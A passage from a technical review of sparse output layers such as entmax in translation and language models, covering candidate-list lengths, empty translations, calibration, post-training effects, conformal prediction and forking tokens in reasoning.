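| Direction | No smoothing | Smoothing 0.01 | Smoothing 0.1 | Growth from none to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.09% | 0.17% | 8.74% | 97 times |
| English to German | 0.08% | 0.14% | 5.67% | 71 times |
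| Japanese to English | 0.12% | 0.19% | 6.13% | 51 times |
| English to Japanese | 0.08% | 0.15% | 7.62% | 95 times |
| Romanian to English | 0.11% | 0.21% | 1.98% | 18 times |
| English to Romanian | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.84% | 12 times |

At 8.74%, the average German-to-English list has roughly 1,500 tokens, which is too long to read as a set of alternatives. The language, data, network and α are the same as for the list of 16.

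The lists grow because smoothing makes the gradient nonzero for tokens that are off the list and did not occur, so training raises their scores slightly at every step. These increases are small enough that the lists still leave out more than 90% of the vocabulary.

Translation quality gives little guidance on which list to prefer, because two models can translate almost equally well and produce lists of very different lengths. From Romanian to English, the score was 30.27 without smoothing and 30.37 with smoothing of 0.1. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, yet the second model's lists were 18 times as long. From German to English, smoothing of 0.01 nearly doubled the length of the list and changed the score from 28.12 to 28.11.

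This makes it harder to treat the support as the set of options a model "really" has. A reader could restore a short list by hiding tokens with tiny probabilities, but would then have to choose a cut-off, as with truncated softmax. The list's length is mainly useful for comparisons within one model, such as between steps.

### The empty translation

In translation, the clearest practical benefit of exact zeros concerns a failure of softmax models, which can rate the empty string as more probable than any other translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find a softmax transformer's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, it was the empty string. Beam search with a width of ten never returned an empty translation, but only because it failed to find the most probable output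 in 57.7% of cases. It scored 30.3 BLEU, against 2.1 for exact search.

Short outputs tend to be more probable because each added token multiplies the probability by a number below one. If every token of a good 30-token translation has a probability of 70%, the whole translation has a probability of about one in 44,000. If the stop token has a probability of one in 10,000 at the first step, the empty translation is more probable. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, the empty string was the most probable output for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) reports that larger language models such as LLaMA can also give the empty answer the highest probability, especially for open-ended requests.

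A sparse model can avoid this by leaving the stop token off the first list. Peters and Martins counted how often the empty string was more probable than the translation beam search had chosen:

| Direction | Softmax, no smoothing | Softmax, 0.1 | 1.5-entmax, no smoothing | 1.5-entmax, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 8.07% | 22.17% | 0.50% | 0.96% |
| English to German | 12.97% | 30.25% | 0.78% | 0.65% |
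| Japanese to English | 23.10% | 34.79% | 0.03% | 15.67% |
| English to Japanese | 14.38% | 31.19% | 0.63% | 13.89% |
| Romanian to English | 9.10% | 54.01% | 0.18% | 35.13% |
| English to Romanian | 4.32% | 47.24% | 0.88% | 44.12% |

Entmax nearly eliminates the problem without smoothing. With smoothing of 0.1, the results vary widely, and for Japanese they differ greatly between training runs.

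Longer lists were not associated with more empty translations. The German-to-English lists grew the most, yet the empty string rarely beat the chosen translation. The English-to-Romanian lists stayed the shortest, at 0.84% of the vocabulary, but the empty string beat the chosen translation in 44% of cases, so even a short list can include the option that most needs to be excluded.

Giving an empty translation zero probability excludes a bad answer, but it can also make a model match its data less closely. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that about 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs in Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament texts, have German text and an empty English side. A model that matched such data perfectly would give the empty translation a nonzero probability. Someone using the translations would prefer the zero, but someone studying the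 model should not infer from it that the training data contained no empty translations.

### Calibration of the top choice

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the tokens it predicts with 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. Peters and Martins sorted predictions into ten groups by the probability of the top token and averaged the gap between probability and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. For German to English without smoothing, this calibration error was 0.146 with softmax and 0.123 with 1.5-entmax. Entmax had the lower error in all six translation directions, so assigning zero probability to some tokens evidently did not make the model more overconfident in its top choice.

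With smoothing of 0.1, the German-to-English errors fell to 0.078 and 0.049. Entmax lost its advantage in two directions, tying with softmax from Romanian to English and doing very slightly worse from English to Japanese. Smoothing made the top probability more trustworthy but the lists much longer, which is a trade-off for anyone who wants to read the outputs.

This measure uses only the most probable token at each step. A model could score well on it while giving the wrong probabilities to all the other tokens on the list, or leaving out tokens that do occur.

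### A fixed cut-off

Entmax has to find a new cut-off, τ, at every step, which is slow when the vocabulary is large. In *Speeding Up Entmax*, Tezekbayev and colleagues introduced α-ReLU, which uses the same formula but fixes τ before training, at the average value that entmax produces in the untrained network. On a large English-to-German data set, training took about 30 hours with softmax, 31 with 1.5-ReLU and 80 with 1.5-entmax. Peters and colleagues had reported a much smaller slowdown for entmax, but the 80 hours are for a version that sorts all 40,000 scores. Sorting only the top 100 made training faster, though still slower than with α-ReLU.

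With α-ReLU, translation scores were about as good as with entmax or better, and the empty string was more probable than the chosen translation in at most 0.3% of cases. α-ReLU's lists were clearly longer than entmax's, although both rules started with about the same cut-off. During training, the model's token scores grew and entmax's cut-off rose with them, while α-ReLU's stayed the same.

α-ReLU uses a fixed cut-off, so whether a token stays on the list depends only on its own score. This is simpler to explain than entmax, where a token can also drop out because its competitors' scores rose. However, α-ReLU's outputs are not true probabilities. They added up to about 1.24 on average on one data set and 1.09 on another, and the formula doesn't guarantee that any token will be above the cut-off.

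Tezekbayev and colleagues also asked two people to rate English-to-Russian translations on a four-point scale. The averages were 3.3 for softmax, 3.2 for 1.5-entmax and 3.3 for 1.5-ReLU, although both sparse rules had scored higher than softmax on BLEU. The raters saw only the finished translations, so their scores can help show whether sparse layers improve translation, but not whether the candidate lists make it easier to interpret.

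### Work since 2025

Recent research on entmax has mostly moved from outputs to other parts of the network, mainly attention. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) studies its use in choosing which parts of a network process each token.

*Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences* (Roulet, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, compared the entmax loss with cross-entropy and several other losses. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 image categories and one correct label per picture, accuracy was 77.6% with the entmax loss at α = 1.5, 76.9% with cross-entropy and 76.1% with the sparsemax loss. Of eleven values of α between 1 and 2, 1.5 did best. The loss at α = 1.5 also performed well in training language models from scratch, fine-tuning them and training small models to imitate larger ones. These results make the entmax loss a plausible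 choice for a modern model for its performance, whether or not readers find its lists of alternatives useful.

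## Training experiments in open-ended text

A story or an encyclopedia article can continue in many ways, whereas a verb has one correct past participle and a sentence has a limited number of good translations. In 2020, researchers trained a sparse output layer on open-ended text, and it left an average of more than 2,500 possible tokens at each step. Measurements on today's chat models suggest that they would need far fewer at most steps, though nobody appears to have trained a sparse chat model.

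### Thousands of possible tokens

In *Sparse Text Generation*, Pedro Martins, Zita Marinho and André Martins started from GPT-2 medium, a softmax model with 345 million parameters. They fine-tuned (further trained) one copy with the entmax loss and another with cross-entropy for comparison. They did this separately on two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 (2 million tokens) and WikiText-103 (100 million), and on BookCorpus, which contains about 11,000 free books.

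They then ran the models on unseen articles from WikiText-103 and counted how many of the 50,257 tokens each rule left possible at each step:

| Rule | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 50,257 | 50,257 | 0 | 50,257 | 50,257 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Nucleus, 95% | 562 | 210 | 1,187 | 1 | 19,945 |
| 1.2-entmax | 2,532 | 1,210 | 2,643 | 1 | 28,364 |

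The model's learned list of possible next tokens was, on average, more than four times as long as the list nucleus sampling produced. It contained about 5% of the vocabulary, compared with about 0.1% in translation. The median list had about 1,200 tokens. At one step, the model assigned zero probability to less than half of its vocabulary.

The researchers saw the long and variable lists as a strength. They suggested that the entmax model might have repeated itself less because it had more tokens to choose from, and that the larger standard deviation showed it adapting more to the context. The generated text supports this view. In 1,000 story continuations, the entmax model used 14,702 different words, compared with 12,008 for nucleus sampling and 15,377 in the human originals. Paid raters gave the entmax stories 3.6 out of 5 for engagement, against 3.2 for nucleus sampling, and rated the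 two equally fluent. Volunteers who chatted with dialogue versions of the models also rated entmax more engaging, 3.9 to 3.3.

A list of possible tokens that helps a model write varied stories can still be useless to read, because no one can take in 1,210 alternatives. A reader may learn something from its length, since a step with one possible token is clearly different from a step with 20,000.

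Even these models gave zero probability to words that people had written. The paper gives the probabilities for a few BookCorpus sentences on which the methods disagreed most. In "besides, i enjoyed having her with me", the entmax model gave zero probability to "besides" and "enjoyed", while the softmax copy gave each 0.02%. In "i miss my parents and my friends", the entmax model gave zero to "miss", which had 0.06% under softmax. A zero therefore doesn't mean that a word is impossible, even in ordinary sentences like these. Because the sentences were chosen for disagreement, they can't show how often this happens.

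### Why α was lower for articles than for dialogue

The researchers tried α values of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 for articles and books. They chose 1.2 for both Wikipedia collections and 1.3 for BookCorpus. For dialogue they tried 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2, and chose 1.5. The dialogue data came from PersonaChat, a set of about 11,000 conversations in which crowd workers played assigned characters.

The researchers chose these values only by how well the model predicted held-out text, without considering the length of the list. A lower α keeps tokens that are further below the top score. The paper does not explain why the higher value worked better for dialogue. It is probably because PersonaChat consists of short everyday remarks, and the model reads a description of its character before it replies. Names, dates and technical terms that few other articles contain can appear almost anywhere in a Wikipedia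 article, so a strict cut-off would remove many tokens that do occur.

On articles, the setting with the best fit produced lists of thousands of tokens. Raising α to 1.5 would have shortened them but made predictions somewhat worse. The researchers measured list length only on WikiText-103, so it is unclear whether the dialogue model's lists were short enough to read.

### Scoring a model that gives zeros

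Researchers usually judge a language model by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability it gave each actual token. A perplexity of 13 means the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among 13 equally likely tokens. If a sparse model gives zero probability to even one token that occurs, its perplexity is infinite.

Martins, Marinho and Martins proposed several measures that avoid this. The simplest, ε-perplexity, adds a small number ε to every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1:

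p′ᵢ = (pᵢ + ε) / (1 + εn)

ε-perplexity is ordinary perplexity computed from the adjusted probabilities. For each method, the researchers used the ε that gave the best result. The drawback is that the adjusted distribution has no zeros, so ε-perplexity doesn't evaluate the model's original sparse distribution.

Their sparsemax score needs no repair. If token x occurs, the score is

p_x + ½(1 − p₁² − p₂² − … − pₙ²)

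The score runs from 0, when a model puts all its probability on a wrong token, to 1, when it puts all its probability on the right one. If a model always puts all its probability on one token, its average score equals its accuracy. A model that gives "cup" 70% and "mug" 30% scores 0.91 if "cup" comes next, 0.51 if "mug" does and 0.21 if anything else does.

The sparsemax score equals one minus half the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. It is a version of the Brier score, so it too gives only a small penalty when a rare event that was assigned zero probability occurs. The researchers used this score to choose α for dialogue and to decide which text models to report. Although the score penalizes zeros so lightly, they still selected a model that kept thousands of tokens.

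Always taking the top token scored best on a third measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, even though it produces repetitive text. This measure is of little use for judging a list of alternatives.

### Training and generation have to match

The researchers also tested whether the gains came from the entmax loss, from the entmax rule at generation time, or from using the two together. On WikiText-103, a higher sparsemax score and a lower ε-perplexity are better:

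| Rule for probabilities | Cross-entropy training: sparsemax score | Cross-entropy training: ε-perplexity | Entmax training: sparsemax score | Entmax training: ε-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.683 | 13.29 | not reported | not reported |
| Top-k | 0.683 | 21.90 | 0.677 | 46.58 |
| Nucleus | 0.686 | 15.51 | 0.668 | 43.19 |
| 1.2-entmax | 0.670 | 20.69 | 0.694 | 13.23 |

Entmax gave the best results when the model used it in both training and generation. Using it only in generation made predictions worse than nucleus sampling did. Using it only in training was even worse by ε-perplexity, which roughly tripled.

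This is probably because softmax training spaces the scores more widely than entmax training does, so the entmax rule removes tokens that a softmax model had rightly kept.

The reverse mismatch, applying softmax to a model trained with entmax, includes too many tokens. If a model trained with 1.2-entmax gives its top token 50%, a token exactly at the cut-off scores 4.35 points lower, and softmax would make it about 1/78 as likely as the top token. The entmax loss does little to lower a token's score once it is below the cut-off, so thousands of tokens could sit near there and together receive more probability than the top token. A developer who wants a trustworthy list therefore has to train the model to produce one.

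The ε-perplexity of 13.23 means the text was about as hard to predict as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens, yet the average list had 2,532 tokens. Most tokens on a typical list must have had very little probability, so the length of the list greatly overstates how undecided the model was.

### The entmax loss in larger models

Roulet and colleagues tested the entmax loss at α = 1.5 by training a larger model from scratch. The model has 1.2 billion parameters and resembles GPT-2 with some modern additions. They trained it on 250 billion tokens of C4, a public collection of web text. On held-out text, its most probable token was correct 48.70% of the time with this loss, 48.66% with cross-entropy and 46.75% with the sparsemax loss.

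The difference between the first two figures is negligible, so α = 1.5 did not reduce accuracy on open-ended web text. This is compatible with the choice of 1.2 for Wikipedia articles, because accuracy depends only on the top token. A model could be as accurate as one trained with cross-entropy and still give zero probability to many tokens that occur. Sparsemax, which has the strictest cut-off, was about two points less accurate.

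The researchers also fine-tuned T5-base, a 250-million-parameter model pretrained with cross-entropy, to summarize news articles from the XSum data set. In one experiment it learned from human summaries. In another, called distillation, it learned to reproduce the probabilities that a larger T5 model gave to each next token. The α = 1.5 and sparsemax losses both beat cross-entropy in each experiment on ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a human summary. A developer could therefore start from an existing open model instead of paying to train a sparse one from scratch.

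In those comparisons, each model generated its summaries with the rule that matched its loss. When Roulet and colleagues regenerated the summaries from the fine-tuned models using softmax throughout, the scores barely changed. Martins, Marinho and Martins seemed to find the opposite, but their earlier ablation scored the probability of every token in human text and truncated the softmax distribution with top-k or nucleus sampling. Roulet and colleagues scored finished summaries, which may hardly change when unlikely tokens gain or lose a little probability.

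The later result is discouraging for interpretability. Roulet and colleagues point out that developers can use the new loss without changing their generation software. A developer who did so would get the better summaries but still sample from softmax, which gives every token a nonzero probability and so doesn't narrow the alternatives to a list. The paper also doesn't report support sizes, so we don't know how long the lists were in the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

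### How post-training narrows the choice

GPT-2 is a "base" model, which continues whatever text it receives. Most people now use models that have also gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by training on which of two answers people prefer or on whether an answer is correct.

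Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how this changes the number of plausible next tokens. Their "branching factor" is e raised to the average Shannon entropy per token. Two equally likely tokens give a branching factor of 2, while a 90/10 split gives about 1.4. They sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and computed the entropy after nucleus sampling had cut the distribution at 90%.

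Base models typically had a branching factor two to five times that of their post-trained versions. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where post-training could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. An assistant often opens with a stock phrase such as "Sure", whereas a base model could treat the same prompt as the start of many kinds of document.

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both contributed to the narrowing in OLMo 2, an open model with published intermediate stages. For the 7-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor on story writing by 42.3% and preference training cut it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion version, the cuts were 14.9% and 25.6%. The difference between base and post-trained models depends on the setting. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, the large Llama 3's branching factor fell only from 1.31 to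 1.28 after post-training.

The number of plausible continuations a model has also depends on the text so far. In most cases the branching factor fell as an answer went on, in both base and post-trained models. When the researchers replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. It also rose when a model working through a task received unexpected feedback, such as news that part of its plan would no longer work. Inserting a single short word from a post-trained model where a base model's next token was uncertain could leave the base model with fewer plausible continuations afterwards.

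A branching factor is an effective number of choices, so it can be small even when the list is long, as the Wikipedia experiment showed. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) directly counted the tokens that each truncation rule kept as ten post-trained models, with 1 billion to about 120 billion parameters, wrote long texts. At a temperature of 1, nucleus sampling at 90% kept a median of two tokens, and min-p with a minimum of one tenth kept a median of one.

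The median for nucleus sampling with GPT-2 was 210 tokens. Post-training explains only part of the difference, since the earlier test used a 95% cut-off and human-written articles, while the newer models were continuing their own text, which is easier for them to predict. Still, a person watching a current model write would usually have one or two candidate tokens to read at each step.

The length of these lists depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the median for nucleus sampling rose from two tokens to about 90,000, because the probabilities were so flat that it took most of the vocabulary to reach 90%. Min-p's median rose only to 14. A sparse layer's lists would also get longer.

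### Forks in reasoning text

A model's uncertainty is spread unevenly across tokens, which an average doesn't show. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, work on problems from a mathematics competition and measured the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. At just over half of them, the entropy was below 0.01. If only two tokens were possible, the top one would then have a probability of about 99.9%. Only 20% of tokens had an entropy above 0.672, about that of a 60–40 choice between two tokens.

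The most predictable tokens usually finished a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression. Those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which often begin a new step in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these "forking tokens". To test whether these tokens matter, the researchers varied the temperature separately at high-entropy positions and at all others. Moderately raising it at high-entropy positions improved the model's scores, while raising it elsewhere gave much worse results and could produce nonsense. Unlikely tokens therefore seem to be usable more often at these positions than in the middle of a word or formula.

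Wang and colleagues trained a larger Qwen3 model by rewarding correct answers. After training, about 87% of the fifth of positions with the highest entropy were the same as in the base model. Training only on the highest-entropy fifth of tokens worked about as well as training on all tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model, and better for larger models.

Readers of candidate lists would naturally look at the forks, where the candidates are often connecting words. A list containing "wait" and "so" suggests that the model might either reconsider or go on, but it does not show what the model would reconsider or which answer it would reach.

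### What lists a sparse chat model might produce

With a sparse output layer, a current chat or reasoning model would probably produce many lists that contain a single token. At half of the steps in Qwen3's reasoning, the alternatives together had perhaps a thousandth of the probability, and the entmax loss barely penalizes a model for removing alternatives that rare. The lists would be longer at forks and after surprising input, and some might contain hundreds or thousands of tokens. A reader could skip the single-token steps and study the rest.

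This is an inference from softmax models. Neither *Sparse Text Generation* nor Roulet and colleagues' paper includes a sparse model with modern post-training. The lists could turn out differently for several reasons, including the choice of α and the use of label smoothing, which made translation lists up to a hundred times longer without changing the task.

Post-training could also shorten the lists even where many answers would be acceptable. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how cross-entropy on a small set of example answers pushes a model towards those answers and away from other plausible ones. A softmax model still gives the neglected answers some probability, but a sparse model might give them zero. Its list would then be short because its developers had collected few examples.

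Sparsity also causes a problem in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers that it has generated itself. A sparse model never generates a token with zero probability, so it cannot earn a reward for using that token. Training on other text might raise the token's score enough to bring it back, but the reward would not raise it directly. Even good alternatives that drop to zero probability early in training could therefore stay there.

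Developers could check all this at moderate cost. They could fine-tune an open base model with the entmax loss, as Roulet and colleagues did with T5, and count the tokens with nonzero probability before and after each stage of post-training.

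## Statistical tests: whether the list holds the right token and the possible answers

Researchers measure coverage, which is how often a list contains the correct item, because the number of tokens on the list does not show this. They can choose a cut-off that brings coverage to a set level. This works well when each case has one right label, and less well on running text. We may still learn little about the answers a model could give from a list that always contains the right next token. To study those answers, researchers make models continue from the alternative tokens and see which answers they reach.

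### Choosing a cut-off from held-out data

Conformal prediction turns any model's scores into lists with a guaranteed coverage. A developer picks a target, say 90%, and collects examples with known answers that were not used in training. For each example, the developer works out how loose the cut-off must be for the list to include the right answer. The developer then uses roughly the 90th percentile of these numbers as the cut-off for every new case.

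With 99 held-out examples, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of the 99 numbers. A new case also has such a number, but we can't compute it until we know the right answer. If the new case resembles the others, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right answer is on the list. This holds even if the model is poor, since a poor model only makes the lists longer.

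The argument requires the held-out examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Photographs drawn at random from one archive meet this condition, but photographs from a new camera may not. The guarantee also holds only on average, so 90% coverage overall could mean 95% on easy cases and 60% on hard ones.

### Entmax supports with guaranteed coverage

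*Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (Campos, Cálem and colleagues, 2025) shows that temperature can serve as the adjustable cut-off for entmax. A label enters the sparsemax support once the temperature exceeds the sum of its deficits to all the higher-scoring labels. In the earlier example with scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.5 and −1.0, C trails A by 1.5 and B by 1.1, so it enters when the temperature exceeds 2.6. For 1.5-entmax, the threshold is half the square root of the sum of the squared deficits, which is 0.93 for C. The developer computes the threshold for the correct label in each held-out example, takes the 90th percentile of these thresholds, and runs the model at that temperature. The labels with nonzero probability then form a conformal list.

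They tested this on three image data sets (CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet) and on 20 Newsgroups, a set of messages to be sorted by topic. They used 40% of each test set to choose the temperature and the rest to measure coverage. With targets of 90% and 99%, the average coverage of the sparsemax and 1.5-entmax lists was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on every data set. Methods based on softmax did about as well, so the coverage comes from the calibration, not sparsity.

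The lists differed more in length. These are the 1.5-entmax results for 30,000 ImageNet pictures, each with one right label out of 1,000:

| Labels on the list | Pictures, 90% target | Coverage | Pictures, 99% target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,939 | 93.3% | 44 | 100% |
| 2–3 | 7,358 | 84.9% | 1,559 | 100% |
| 4–6 | 1,407 | 72.8% | 5,196 | 99.8% |
| 7–10 | 262 | 58.8% | 7,585 | 99.7% |
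| 11 or more | 34 | 55.9% | 15,616 | 98.2% |

With the 90% target, longer lists were less reliable, and the right label was missing from about four in ten lists of eight labels. The 99% target largely fixed this, but more than half of the lists then had over ten labels. Sparsemax did worse, listing over ten labels for 29,823 of the 30,000 pictures. A standard softmax method, which keeps every label above a fixed probability, did so for only 8,372.

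The procedure also loses part of the sparse list's appeal, because the temperature that sets where the list stops is now chosen after training, as the cutoff is in truncation. The model's scores still determine the order of the labels. The guarantee does not apply at the model's ordinary temperature.

### Coverage in running text

*Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) tested whether the tokens kept by nucleus sampling include the actual next word at least as often as their total probability implies. The test used OPT, a family of open softmax models, on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Tokens that held 90% of the probability included the next word less than 90% of the time. For the lists to include the next word at any given rate, they had to hold more than that share of the probability, and slightly more for larger models.

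The shortfall was worst where the model seemed most certain. It often put nearly all its probability on a few function words, such as articles and prepositions, while human writers varied more. Readers would naturally trust short lists most, so errors in them are a particular problem. To correct this, the researchers sorted steps by entropy and calibrated a separate cut-off for each tenth.

Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, found that this remedy produced enormous lists. Their alternative stores the model's hidden state at each step of the held-out text, along with how much probability the list would have needed there to include the right token. At a new step, it looks up the 100 most similar stored states and sets the cut-off from those, giving closer matches more weight. They tried the methods on web text and on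 German-to-English translation:

| Method | Web text (OPT, 350 million parameters): coverage | Share of vocabulary | Translation (M2M100, 1.2 billion): coverage | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 89.1% | 5% | 83.4% | 38% |
| Conformal, by entropy | 99.1% | 90% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Conformal, nearest neighbours | 94.3% | 17% | 88.7% | 25% |

Any list that holds 90% of the vocabulary will have excellent coverage. The nearest-neighbour lists are much better, but at 17% of the vocabulary they still hold thousands of tokens, far too many to read. Both models are small and old by current standards, and a better model would reach the same coverage with shorter lists.

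These lists all come from softmax models. It would be easy to run the equivalent test on a model with a sparse output layer by feeding it fresh human text and counting how often it gave the actual next token zero probability. The calibration figures for sparse translation models cover only the top token.

### When a model reads its own text

Words in a text are not exchangeable, since each depends on the ones before it and their order matters. Ravfogel and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their calibration with a single token from each sentence, which makes the examples nearly independent, and they got similar results. But people wrote the held-out text. A model generating an answer predicts each word from its own earlier ones, and after one odd choice its context may be unlike anything in the calibration data.

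In free generation there is also no right next token to compare the list with, so Ulmer and colleagues could measure coverage only by feeding the model the reference text. The theory they used allows for data that are not exchangeable, but it guarantees less coverage the more the new case differs from the old ones. They acknowledge that this reduction is hard to estimate or bound. Changing the software's settings causes a similar problem. According to *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), a guarantee obtained under one configuration does not carry over to another, even when the tasks stay the same.

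Guarantees for single steps also weaken quickly over a whole answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoVeR* that an earlier method guarantees a fixed coverage at each step, but its guarantee for the whole sequence is only that coverage raised to the power of the number of steps. With 90% coverage at each of 20 steps, the guarantee for the sequence is 12%. Guaranteeing 90% for the whole sequence would require about 99.5% at each step, and therefore a longer list. The actual coverage can be higher than the guarantee, for instance if the misses cluster in a few difficult sentences.

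Chen and colleagues also warn that common tokens mostly determine the cut-off when all tokens share one. Average coverage can look good even when the lists miss most rare tokens. Their method groups tokens whose scores behave similarly and gives each group its own cut-off, so rare tokens can have a looser one.

### Many tokens, one meaning

Suppose a translation model keeps 16 tokens at each of 20 steps, where 16 is the average for the German-to-English model described earlier. That allows 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴, different sequences. But real lists vary in length, which changes the total. If half the steps kept one token and the other half kept 31, the average would still be 16, but there would be only 31¹⁰, or about 800 trillion, sequences, which is more than a billion times fewer. Neither figure is a proper count, because choosing a different token at one step changes the lists at all later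 steps.

Nor is it a count of different answers. Kotla and Kotla (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, built short lists for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, by discarding most of the vocabulary and lowering the temperature. After "The atomic number of oxygen is", the list was "8", "eight" and "the". The first two are the same answer, and "the" probably introduces it. After "The capital of France is", the list was "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". Kotla and Kotla interpret this as a model that is sure of the fact and unsure only of the phrasing. That is plausible, but the list cannot confirm it, because "the city of" could lead to Paris or to Lyon. (One of their variants covered only 76.4% of cases against a target of 90%, which is hard to square with a properly calibrated cut-off, so the examples are more useful than the statistics.)

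To measure uncertainty about the answer itself, researchers sample complete answers and group them by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put two answers in the same group if a second model judges that each implies the other, given the question. They add the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy of the totals, which they call semantic entropy. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with 50% probability, "It's Paris" with 40% and "London" with 10%. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two lowers it to 0.33. On two question sets, semantic entropy was better than measures that ignore meaning at predicting whether OPT's answers were correct.

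The result depends on how well the second model compares answers. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the usual tools on pairs of sampled answers. Models trained to detect implication gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." General-purpose sentence encoders had the opposite problem, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact.

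Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement on answers sampled from Llama 3.1. It learned to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect answers far from correct ones. Substituting it into existing methods improved 120 of 126 results. The average AUROC, which is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, rose from 0.68 for the strongest earlier method to 0.76. Guessing would score 0.5, so many errors still go undetected at 0.76. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time looks completely certain on all such measures.

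Sampling also misses rare answers. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to sets of sampled answers, accounts for this by estimating the lowest error rate that a given number of samples can support. It offers no guarantee below that rate. In principle, a sparse output layer could do better, because a search can prove that a list of answers is complete, as it did for word inflection. For ordinary text, such a proof is infeasible because there are 800 trillion sequences to search.

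### Following the alternatives to an answer

Even when the list of likely next tokens is short, those tokens can lead to very different final answers. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured how the likely final answer shifts as a model writes. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question by always taking its most probable token. Then, at each position in that answer, they took every token with a probability of at least 5% (up to ten) and had the model write 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. Weighting these by the probabilities gave a distribution over final answers at every position. The procedure used about a million tokens per question.

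One question was about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the next token the model wrote "Mia", and it then named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. After that token, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer. If the model had written "Robin" instead, the distribution of final answers would have been completely different. A list at that position could have shown a reader the alternative. The earlier lists concerned the wording of the introduction, and the later ones appeared after the model had already written "Mia".

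Sometimes the token that determines the answer looks trivial, and a reader couldn't tell from the candidates that it matters. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

Bigelow and colleagues ran a statistical test for abrupt changes on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names and in 43% of answers to a broad multiple-choice exam. The rate was 27% to 32% for two sets of mathematics problems and one set of multi-step factual questions, 7% for short stories, and zero for a coin-flip puzzle.

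With 30 continuations from each alternative, some of the apparent movement is noise. An answer that comes up half the time typically varies by about nine percentage points between batches of that size. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the exercise with 200 continuations for each alternative, on 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, using 1.77 billion tokens. Most of the small jumps disappeared, leaving long stretches in which the distribution of answers stayed flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few sharp forks. The noise shrank as the number of samples grew, almost exactly as expected from random sampling.

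Most alternatives on most lists probably make little difference to the answer, and a few matter a great deal. The evidence is limited to multiple-choice questions, small models and continuations of at most 1,536 tokens, which are much shorter than the reasoning of current models. Checking only every few tokens saves money but can miss the forks, where an alternative token would change the answer. Bigelow and colleagues effectively missed them when they checked every 32 tokens.

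The list alone is a poor guide to where the forks are. High entropy means the model has several options, but *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that these are often equivalent, as with "company" and "company's". Continuing the text from each option separates such cases from real forks. The candidates can also be less telling than words like "wait" and "however", which Wang and colleagues found at uncertain positions. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses the model's confidence to choose where to branch. On competition mathematics, its most frequent branching tokens were digits, variables and signs such as "=" and "+", and 83% of the branches on one exam came during or right after a key step.

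This also limits what an exact zero can rule out. If a sparse model had given "Mia" zero probability at the decisive position, it might still have written "Robin", reversed itself two sentences later, and given the wrong answer. Ruling out an answer requires showing that every token sequence leading to it includes a token with zero probability.

### Filling several positions at once

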